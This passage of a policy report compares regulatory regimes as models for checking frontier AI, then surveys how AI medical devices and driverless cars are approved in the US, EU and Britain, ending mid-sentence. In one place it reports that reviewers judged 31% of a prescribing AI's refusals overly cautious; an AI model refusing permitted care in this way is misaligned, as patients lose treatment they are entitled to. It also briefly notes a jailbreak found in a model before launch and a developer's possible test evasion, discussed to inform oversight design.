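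Congress addressed both problems in December 2020. It required manufacturers to disclose details of safety-critical systems, banned managers from interfering with the representatives, and gave the FAA a say in choosing them. The law seems to have partly helped. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still influence the representatives' pay. That January, a door plug had blown out of a MAX in flight because Boeing workers had left out four bolts. This manufacturing error is weak evidence of how well the new law works for designs, but the FAA was supposed to be supervising the factory as well.

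Safety staff at a frontier AI developer are in much the same position as Boeing's representatives. They know the model better than any outsider and depend on the company for their salaries and shares. An authority could sensibly use their test results but would be unwise to let them decide whether the model passes.

### The implants that nobody opened

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared, and sold them to some 300,000 women worldwide. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system, but its assessors announced their visits in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the evidence. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures.

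After a German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine the maker's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The court left compensation for patients to national law, and French and German courts then reached different results.

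This standard catches careless assessors but does little to stop a manufacturer who hides the evidence of fraud. The EU has since raised the standard with a 2017 law on medical devices, which requires an unannounced visit at least once every five years and made notified bodies requalify under stricter rules. Only about 20 had done so when the law began to apply in May 2021, compared with more than 50 under the old rules. Manufacturers faced long waits, and the EU postponed some deadlines to as late as 2028. The new visits would make a fraud like PIP's harder to hide, but no good figures show whether devices have become safer.

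An AI developer could cheat more easily than PIP did by submitting one version of a model and selling another. An assessor can guard against this by buying the product anonymously and running the same tests on it, which costs far less for software than for implants.

### Ratings that the seller paid for

Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors relied on a few rating agencies to judge how safe bonds were. The bank that issued a bond paid for its rating. It could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the one that gave the best grade. In 2006 Moody's put its top grade on about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of that year's top-rated mortgage securities, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

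In a Council on Foreign Relations article, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. It's a good analogy, but how the agencies were paid was not the only cause of the bad ratings. Their models also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, and a publicly funded agency could have made the same mistake.

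Congress reformed the credit rating industry in 2010. A new office at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, inspects every rating agency each year, and the agencies must keep sales staff out of rating decisions. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) found no sign that the law had made ratings of corporate bonds more accurate. Rating agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, apparently to protect themselves from blame. An AI tester who feared lawsuits more than losing clients might likewise fail too many safe models.

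The Senate had voted for a bolder change, under which a public board would have chosen the rating agency for each new mortgage-backed bond. The bank would still have paid, but could no longer have shopped around for a good grade. This reform dealt most directly with the conflict of interest, but Congress replaced it with a study. The SEC never adopted the reform, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

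*Regulatory Markets*, by Hadfield and Clark (2023), proposes that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. Competition between these regulators could produce better tests, or companies could again shop for the regulator that gives the best grade. To tell which is happening, the government would have to rerun some of the tests. Thomas (2026) objects in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that this duplicates the work and that one industry body could do it instead.

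### The brokers' own regulator

Thomas has in mind the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that nearly every American brokerage firm must join. It writes rules, inspects its 3,000-plus members and can expel them. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. The SEC supervises FINRA and hears appeals. Minor rule changes take effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. This speed would be useful for updating AI tests.

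FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), ran the Nasdaq stock market and regulated it badly in the 1990s. Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two economists noticed that Nasdaq dealers hardly ever quoted odd eighths for many leading shares, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. In 1996 the SEC found that NASD had enforced its rules poorly and that dealers had undue influence over it. NASD had to accept 14 undertakings, including substantial public representation in its governance. Trading costs fell afterwards, but the SEC also changed the trading rules at about that time, so the governance changes may not explain much of the fall.

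The public majority on FINRA's board may not last. On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026). The board now has 12 public seats, 10 industry seats and one for the chief executive. FINRA argues that it no longer owns Nasdaq and that professional staff decide its enforcement cases. Selling Nasdaq removed one conflict of interest, but brokers still have reasons to want a lenient regulator. Congress could protect an AI body from the same reversal by writing the public majority into the statute.

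Purely public regulators can also fail. FINRA and NASD examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, but the SEC missed it too, despite detailed warnings from an outside analyst.

Government oversight of self-regulation has also grown over time. A Cato Institute article from August 2026 describes how the SEC at first let exchanges govern themselves and kept its own powers in reserve. In 1975 Congress made more of their rules and disciplinary decisions subject to federal review. More recently, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC reviews the case. A self-regulatory AI body that could keep a model off the market would face the same demand for review, so it might not be much faster than a government agency.

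### A FINRA for AI

After the improvised vetting of June 2026, the heads of the main AI companies wanted a more predictable process. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind basically agreed that outsiders should test frontier models before release.

Hassabis published the most detailed plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. A new standards body, funded mostly by industry and with independent experts on its board, would test frontier models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.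 The plan could cover open models, which the administration's secret framework leaves out, and foreign ones.

The plan doesn't specify who would decide when the tests are reliable enough to be compulsory. If industry representatives had a lot of influence over that decision, the voluntary stage could last a long time.

The administration was working on something similar. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Officials hadn't decided how to fund it or which tests it would run. They then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the effort had stalled. Brokers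 obey FINRA because a statute leaves them little choice, so an executive order would have been a weak basis for the new regulator anyway.

Nguyen and colleagues support the general idea but ask how the body would stay independent of the companies that fund it, and how it would protect findings that foreign spies would want. They also ask why allies and the public should trust it, how it would get access to models and skilled staff, and how it could certify anything while the science of testing is so immature.

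The article proposes splitting the work. Only funders outside the industry would pay for deciding what counts as "safe". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions such as RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, would run the evaluations. Companies would commit money and access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. This is a better safeguard than board seats alone. But the article is less clear about who would pay the evaluators, and they are in the same position as the rating agencies were.

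On testing, they recommend certifying a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring rather than individual versions of a model. An auditor could then approve a procedure without finding out whether it works, as with Europe's platform audits. So the oversight body would still have to test models, even if it called the results provisional.

FINRA has thousands of members, while Thomas expects an AI body to have about a dozen. Supervisors could watch each one closely, but a single powerful member would have far more influence over the body than any broker has over FINRA. Graham Steele worries about a system that benefits a few incumbents at the public's expense. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, he accepts that self-regulation could be part of AI policy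 but not the whole of it.

Thomas replies that the cost of compliance won't keep many rivals out of frontier AI. That answers only part of the objection, because a dozen companies could also agree on tests they all find easy. To guard against this, Thomas proposes independent directors and a supervising agency with the final say.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

That agency would now be much more exposed to pressure from the President. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (29 June 2026), the Supreme Court held that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will, although Congress had allowed dismissal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The court also overruled whatever remained of a 1935 precedent that had protected such commissioners.

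The court treated the FTC's work as executive power, which the Constitution gives to the President, because the FTC makes binding rules, enforces the law through its own hearings, and sues companies in federal court. An AI regulator that set standards for models and fined developers would do at least some of the same things. Congress could create one, but probably couldn't stop the President from firing its leaders.

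The majority saw this as an advantage, because voters know whom to blame when every official answers to one elected person. It added that agencies free of the President tend to depend more on Congress. For AI, the worry is that a President could fire a regulator who objected to a friendly company's model. In September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

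The court left open whether its ruling applies to the Federal Reserve, the central bank. It also accepted that Congress may set up independent bodies to help with its own work, and distinguished the power to sue from powers to investigate and inform. An AI testing body that reported to Congress and had no power to punish anyone might therefore keep its independence, but would depend on the executive branch to act on its findings.

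A private body like FINRA would face the same problem. The ruling doesn't discuss such bodies, but Justice Sotomayor's dissent named the SEC, which supervises FINRA, among the agencies affected (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A President who can dismiss the SEC's commissioners has some control over every body they supervise. Loosening that supervision creates a different legal risk, because courts have allowed private bodies to exercise coercive power only when they remain subordinate to public officials. The Cato article suggests several small private bodies, each under an existing agency, with the government making all decisions to punish a company or block a model. That arrangement looks more likely to survive in court than one private AI regulator with all the powers.

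Two other protections matter more after the ruling. If a statute requires the regulator to publish test results and reasons, a new appointee can't quietly reverse a decision. If courts can review approvals as well as refusals, people other than a developer who was refused can challenge an approval granted as a political favour.

### Could AI copy the accountants?

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, would avoid a federal regulator altogether. Gadinis wants a board like the one that sets international accounting standards to write standards for frontier AI, and auditors to check that developers follow them. The accounting board began in 1973 as a committee set up by accountants' professional bodies, and for decades it was a kind of club. After the SEC refused to recognise its rules, it separated from the industry in 2001, and its members became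 full-time and gave up their ties to firms. Since 2009 a group of public authorities has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not the standards it writes. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards.

An industry body can become more independent, though here it took 28 years and pressure from a government agency. Political pressure can also change private standards. In October 2008, under pressure from European governments, the accounting board skipped its usual consultation and let banks reclassify some assets to avoid reporting losses.

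Standards also need honest auditors. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company and a large client, before Enron's fraud came to light in 2001. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors, under the SEC's supervision. So the accounting model also relies on a supervisor that answers to the President. The administration gave the PCAOB new leadership in early 2026, and Jacobin's *Donald Trump Is Kneecapping Corporate Oversight* (2026) reported that one new member had been a senior partner at a firm the board inspects.

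Such an appointment is a warning sign of regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favour those it regulates. It isn't proof, because many people who understand big audits learned the work at big audit firms. AI has the same problem, since much of the best expertise on frontier models is inside the companies that build them.

### The people and the money

Government salaries make it hard to hire these experts. Most US federal employees can earn no more than $197,200 in 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that stock awards at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Britain's AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs in 2025 at up to about £145,000.

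The institute nevertheless had more than 100 technical staff by then, nearly three times the 36 people in the EU unit that evaluates models. Gadinis reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch. Good researchers will evidently accept lower pay for interesting work and early access to models. It is less certain that they will stay for long, and a regulator's work is more routine than a research institute's.

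An industry body could pay more. Thomas also suggests that developers lend it their own staff to help write audit rules. These staff would bring current knowledge, but they would expect to return to their employers, which would put them uncomfortably close to the position of Boeing's representatives. Nguyen and colleagues would instead make evaluation a profession, with stable careers and rules on conflicts of interest. For example, a two-year ban on joining companies they had tested would make testers less likely to go easy on a future employer. It would also deter some applicants, so the body would have to pay more.

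Reviews need not cost the industry much. Suppose a dozen developers each release four models a year, and each review occupies ten testers for a month. Four teams could handle those 48 reviews if the releases were evenly spread, but they won't be, so suppose the body employs eight teams, or 80 people, at $500,000 each including overheads. The annual bill would be $40 million, or about $3.3 million per developer, excluding computing. Recruiting 80 good testers would probably be harder than paying for them. These figures are invented, and a thorough review might need several times as many people.

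Industry money is therefore acceptable if the companies can't use it as leverage. A levy set by statute would prevent a developer from withholding its share after a bad result. The public authority could also assign testers to each model, as the Senate once proposed for bond ratings. Any fines should go to the treasury rather than the testers, who would otherwise gain from finding breaches. FINRA (2026) has a weaker version of this safeguard, keeping its fines apart from its operating budget and restricting how it may spend them.

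## How is AI in health care checked?

Health care already has a form of prior approval for AI. The United States, Britain and the EU treat much medical AI as a medical device, like a scanner or a pacemaker, and an official or outside assessor must approve many devices before they go on sale. But the check is often light. In the United States, about 96% of the AI devices on the regulator's list reached the market because they resembled an earlier product, and many had no clinical study to support them. The chatbots that millions of people ask about their symptoms usually get no check at all, because they don't legally count as devices.

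### When is software a medical device?

Under American law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. This includes a program that measures a tumour on a scan, but not one that books the scan. A company can therefore change whether the FDA regulates a product by changing what it claims the product is for.

Congress exempted some kinds of software from the definition of a medical device in 2016, as DLA Piper's *FDA updates its Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidances* (2026) explains. One exemption covers decision support software, which advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, and the professional must be able to review the reasons for its advice rather than rely mainly on the advice itself.

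The emergency department's triage tool reads no images, so its status as a medical device would depend on whether a nurse can see why it rated a patient as non-urgent. In 2022 the FDA classified software for urgent decisions as a medical device, because busy staff have little time to check it.

### Three routes to the American market

Most devices in the FDA's lowest risk class need no review, and other devices normally take one of three routes to authorization. *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026), a guide from the software vendor IntuitionLabs, used submission numbers to sort the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices by route. The list had 1,614 entries on 5 September 2026.

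| Route | When it applies | What the maker must show | AI devices on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo | The device is new in kind but not high-risk | Safety and effectiveness for its stated use | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk | Safety and effectiveness, with its own clinical investigations | 21 (1.3%) |

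For 510(k) clearance, the new device must have the same purpose as the older one, and any technological differences must not raise new questions about safety. The maker of an image-reading tool can often meet this standard without testing it on new patients, by running it on stored scans and comparing its results with specialists' readings.

The De Novo route requires more evidence than the 510(k) route. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised through De Novo in 2018, detects eye disease in people with diabetes without a doctor reading the image. Its maker tested it on 900 patients in ordinary clinics. It caught about 87% of those with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it (its specificity). Once the FDA has authorised a device this way, other companies can use it as the older device for comparison in their own 510(k) applications.

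In premarket approval, an outside panel normally examines the first device of each kind, in public.

The list is incomplete. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that staff compile it mainly by searching public documents for AI terms. But the share of devices that used 510(k) looks reliable, since a separate study covered by AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* also found 96.2% (1,376 of 1,430 devices). Authorisations are growing quickly. The FDA authorised 33 AI devices from 1995 to 2015, and MedTech Dive reports a record 331 in 2025 alone.

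*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* objects that 510(k) lets gaps in the evidence pass from one device to the next, since the older device used for comparison may itself have had little clinical testing. This is a serious problem for a tool that recommends treatment, but it matters less for one that measures the volume of a heart chamber, because anyone can check the result against a careful manual measurement.

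### Approving an update before it exists

The FDA partly addresses the problem of AI systems changing after review by letting a maker submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) calls for the plan to describe the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release updates covered by the plan without applying again.

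In this invented example, a company sells a tool that flags head scans that show signs of bleeding, so that a radiologist reads them first. Under the plan, the company may retrain the tool on scans from new hospitals. After each retraining, it must test the tool on 1,000 scans that were not used to develop it, 200 with bleeding and 800 without. Sensitivity must be at least 92% and specificity at least 86%.

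The first retrained version finds 188 of the 200 bleeds (94%) and correctly clears 696 of the other 800 scans (87%), so the company can release it. The next version finds 194 bleeds (97%) but correctly clears only 656 of the other scans (82%). The company needs the FDA's permission to sell this version, even though it misses half as many bleeds as the first.

In a hospital with 10,000 scans a year, of which 500 show bleeding, the second version would find 15 more bleeds but raise 475 more false alarms. Radiologists who get about 32 extra false alarms for each extra bleed the tool finds may start to ignore it, so the FDA has a good reason to want a say.

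The limits also need careful wording. With 188 bleeds found out of 200, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to 97%, so the first version's true sensitivity could be below the limit it passed. A stricter plan would apply the limit to the bottom of the interval and keep the limit fixed. If each version could instead be 2 points worse than the one before, five updates could take the tool 10 points below what the FDA reviewed. The company also needs new test scans from time to time, or it will gradually select versions that happen to suit the old ones.

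A plan for retraining wouldn't let the company sell the tool for a new purpose, such as detecting strokes. It also wouldn't cover replacing the underlying model, as the triage company did. Few makers have used these plans so far, according to research that IntuitionLabs cites, and nobody has established why.

### Does the review catch bad devices?

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of these. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

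The team then compared devices, adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. The team suggests that the FDA require tests on new patients, or grant clearances that expire unless the maker supplies further evidence.

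Recalls are a poor measure of safety, however. A company with thousands of customers is more likely to hear about a fault than one with ten, so a small company may have no recalls only because nobody noticed the faults in its devices. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and better monitoring may explain some of that difference.

A later study weakens the evidence for a link between missing validation and recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices. Makers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but the gap shrank when the team took other features into account. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7%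 with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped heavily.

The factor most strongly linked to recalls was whether the AI came as part of a machine. Makers had recalled 12.1% of those devices, compared with 2.1% of software sold alone. A company may recall a scanner for a mechanical fault unrelated to its AI. Lee and colleagues didn't account for whether the AI was part of a machine, so their figure of 2.8 may partly reflect hardware problems.

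Ren and colleagues also found that the most common problem among recalled devices was people using them in ways the maker hadn't expected, which a test on stored scans can't detect, however many scans it includes.

The gaps in the evidence are clearer than their effect on recalls. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, makers had reported clinical performance studies for half of the devices when the FDA authorised them. For a quarter, they said they had done none. Fewer than a third of the studies reported results separately by sex, so regulators often couldn't tell from the published record whether a device worked equally well for men and women.

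Hardly anyone has tested whether these devices improve patients' health. The paper on 1,357 devices found evidence on this for only three. Large trials are possible, though. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support, and screening with AI support detected 29% more cancers. Requiring a trial that size before clearance would be excessive for a tool that sharpens images but reasonable for one that decides who sees a doctor.

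### The sepsis model that hospitals adopted without device review

Epic, a large supplier of electronic records to American hospitals, gave its customers a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although it hadn't gone through FDA review. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an outside test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of them.

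The model caught only 33% of the sepsis cases at the tested threshold. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. It also added little to what doctors already knew. Of 2,552 sepsis cases, it identified 183 in which the patient hadn't received antibiotics in time.

In its own documents, Epic reported that the model scored 0.76 to 0.83 on a common measure of accuracy, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it. Wong and colleagues found a score of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic replied that hospitals have to tune the model before they use it, and later released a new version that hospitals can train on their own data. Epic and Wong's team also defined sepsis differently, which probably explains part of the gap between their scores.

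FDA review might not have caught the problem. Epic could have submitted its own encouraging results from past records, and the FDA often accepts that kind of evidence under 510(k). A test at one hospital exposed the weakness, and the people who ran it had access to the records and didn't sell the model. So hospitals need local tests even for cleared devices, but small hospitals rarely have anyone to run them.

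### What the FDA's 2026 guidance leaves out

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision support and wellness products. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the FDA had made such substantial changes without asking for public comment.

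Earlier guidance treated software as a device if it gave a doctor a single recommendation instead of several options. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions for exemption. This spares companies from adding pointless alternatives. But a tired doctor is most likely to accept a recommendation without checking it when it is the only one given.

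Boubker, writing for the law firm Foley & Lardner, sees the new guidance as relaxing the rules for wearable devices too. A company needs no FDA review to sell a wristband that estimates blood pressure if it presents the number as wellness information and makes no claim about disease. In 2025 Apple instead obtained FDA clearance for a feature that warns people of possible hypertension. Only Apple had to show the FDA its evidence, though users may draw the same conclusion from a high reading on the wristband as from Apple's warning.

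### Medical and mental-health chatbots

OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health. A general chatbot isn't a medical device as long as its maker doesn't offer it for diagnosis or treatment, even if people use it that way. Doctors also consult these chatbots, and the FDA doesn't regulate how doctors practise medicine.

Review requirements can put specialised products at a disadvantage. Woebot Health, which made a therapy chatbot with mostly scripted replies, closed its app in June 2025, and its founder largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Its users could still seek support from a general chatbot that had faced no review. Illinois banned AI therapy that summer, but its law is aimed at products and professionals offering therapy, so people can still discuss depression with ChatGPT.

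Companies could test therapy chatbots properly. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College, researchers assigned 210 adults with mental-health problems to the chatbot or a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression. The result is encouraging, but some of the improvement could have come from the attention people received. Staff also watched the conversations for signs of danger, which a company selling a commercial app might not pay for.

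The FDA hasn't settled how to review medical devices that use generative AI. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that the FDA had authorised none by September 2026. In August the agency published a discussion paper, which FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says does not change policy. In a passage quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA said the difficulty is that the range of possible questions and answers may be too large to test in the usual way.

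The paper discusses combining standard tests with a check in clinical use before a device is sold. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterward. Since drug makers often failed to finish the post-approval studies they had promised, the FDA would need an easy way to suspend a chatbot whose maker stopped reporting. The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

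### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone further and let AI take on part of a doctor's job. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can exempt a company from state rules for one to three years. State and federal laws don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

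The first pilot, run by the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including some for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can't start a new treatment or renew controlled drugs. A doctor must authorise every renewal in the first phase. In the second, the company will check 10% of cases, and in the third, a random sample.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed 91% of the time. Doctronic also reports a 97% figure, which counts cases where either the first doctor or a second one approved. This figure makes the AI look better because a second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had hesitated, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it.

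The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about a new symptom, they might not have known about it. The state has started an independent review, which could fix this by having outside doctors interview a sample of the patients.

Reviewers also thought 31% of the AI's clinical refusals were overly cautious, and the company says it can tune the system to approve more. That would help some patients, but the earlier results would then be from a different system, as with the retrained scan reader.

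*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) lists a doctor's review of the first 250 patients among the pilot's safeguards. Even if those 250 cases produced no serious errors, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2% (3 divided by 250, a standard approximation at 95% confidence). If the service handled 100,000 renewals a year, that could mean up to 1,200 serious errors annually. Utah would need thousands of cases without a serious error to rule out a rate of one in a thousand.

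About three months into the Doctronic pilot, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit, and there was no robust evidence of benefit yet. In April the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the pilot only after it began. The office kept the pilot running and formed a joint working group with the board.

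Utah has since approved a pilot in which AI from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, with doctors overseeing it in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). This is a bigger step than renewing a prescription, because no doctor has chosen the drug beforehand.

The phases are a good idea because they compare the AI with doctors on real patients, a test many cleared devices have never had. But the office that grants the exemption also promotes the programme, so the phases would be more convincing if Utah published, before each one, the error rate that would stop it.

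### Britain's test programme and commission

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, applies medical device rules from 2002. These rules put a lot of software in the lowest risk class, where makers certify their own products. The MHRA plans to move much of this software into higher classes, which would require an outside assessor.

In 2024 the MHRA started the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies, regulators and health service staff work together on products that don't fit the rules well. One early project studied how to detect invented statements in AI-written summaries of radiology reports. Taking part doesn't mean a product is approved. The programme produces test methods that the MHRA can later ask every maker to use. However, it has included only a handful of products at a time, and the companies that volunteer are probably more careful than most.

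In September 2025 the MHRA also launched a national commission on regulating AI in health care, chaired by Alastair Denniston, an eye specialist, and asked it to recommend a new framework in 2026. Its remit includes how to share responsibility between companies, hospitals and individual doctors. The Epic case suggests why that is hard, since the company expected hospitals to tune the model, while many hospitals may have expected it to work without tuning.

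### Europe's two sets of rules

The EU's 2017 medical device law, which tightened the rules after the PIP implant fraud, usually requires a notified body to assess software that supplies information for diagnosis or treatment, so the maker can't certify it alone. The maker must also provide a clinical evaluation, which can draw on published studies or data about an equivalent device. Europe has no official list of AI devices like the FDA's, so nobody can easily count how many have passed or compare their recall rates.

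Because these devices need an outside assessment, the AI Act also counts them as high-risk. Industry groups asked lawmakers to change this in the Digital Omnibus, but they refused. The text that the European Parliament (2026) adopted in June amends the AI Act and the laws on aviation and machinery, but not the device laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing considers it settled that AI medical devices must meet both sets of rules. The AI Act's rules for these devices apply from August 2028.

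In practice, one notified body should examine both sets of requirements in a single procedure. The device law requires the triage tool to be safe and to perform as its maker claims. The AI Act also requires that the training records represent the patients the tool will serve, that the tool keep logs, and that a nurse be able to overrule it.

*AI omnibus* (2026), by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, criticizes overlapping obligations and estimates that removing double assessment saves a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. That figure comes from an interested party and concerns the firms that won relief, mainly machinery makers. A single procedure should avoid some of the duplication for medical devices, but the assessor has to check more, and few assessors know both medicine and machine learning.

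In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate change, described in LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), that would remove medical devices from the AI Act's main regime. Machinery has already been removed. If lawmakers agree, the protection for patients will depend on whether the Commission copies the requirements for training data and logs into the device law. With or without the change, a general chatbot would not count as a medical device if its maker disclaims any medical purpose, because European device law also depends on what the maker intends.

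## How is AI in transport checked?

In Europe, an authority must approve a driverless car's driving system before the car goes on sale. The US government lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles and investigates when something goes wrong. California also requires permits, which a company earns in stages. Britain has passed a law that makes one company responsible for how each car drives, but most of it isn't in force yet.

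Fatal crashes are so rare that no practical amount of test driving can show in advance that a new driverless car will kill fewer people than human drivers. The strongest evidence comes from cars that already carry passengers. A regulator therefore needs a way to keep the first fleets small and learn quickly what they do wrong.

### Self-certification and permits in the United States

NHTSA, the federal regulator, sets safety standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, but not for how well a computer drives. A company can put its driving system into a car that already meets the standards, as Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo has done, without showing NHTSA any test results.

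NHTSA's powers apply mostly after vehicles are on the road. It can demand documents, investigate a suspected defect and order a recall. Since June 2021 an order has also required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, including those that injure someone or set off an airbag. In 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five.

The equipment standards assume a human driver, so a maker needs an exemption to sell cars without ordinary controls, for at most 2,500 vehicles a year. In June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles built only for automated driving. In *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*, Popa (2026) expects this to help Tesla's Cybercab and the robotaxi company Zoox. Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without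 Steering Wheels* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA would "absolutely" consider ending the steering-wheel requirement too.

The administration is also working on requirements for how driverless cars perform on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA plans to ask the public how it should measure safety and expects to eventually list driving skills that a vehicle must show in objective, repeatable tests. This work is at an earlier stage than the brake-pedal proposal, so the government may remove old requirements well before it adds new ones.

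States decide who may operate self-driving vehicles on their roads, and many require little. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Each permit is a form of prior approval, but some of the evidence for the later permits comes from driving under the earlier ones.

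### Type approval in the EU

The EU has had a procedure for approving driverless systems since 2022, and the AI Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers vehicles that drive within a fixed area, travel a fixed route between two hubs, or park themselves. The manufacturer must show that its system is free of "unreasonable risk", meaning that it doesn't increase overall risk compared with a human driver doing a similar job in similar conditions.

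The authority examines the manufacturer's safety concept, audits its safety management and checks whether its simulations are credible. It also tests the vehicle in the most relevant traffic situations. Some of the requirements are exact. When another car cuts in front, for example, the system must avoid a crash if the time left before impact is more than

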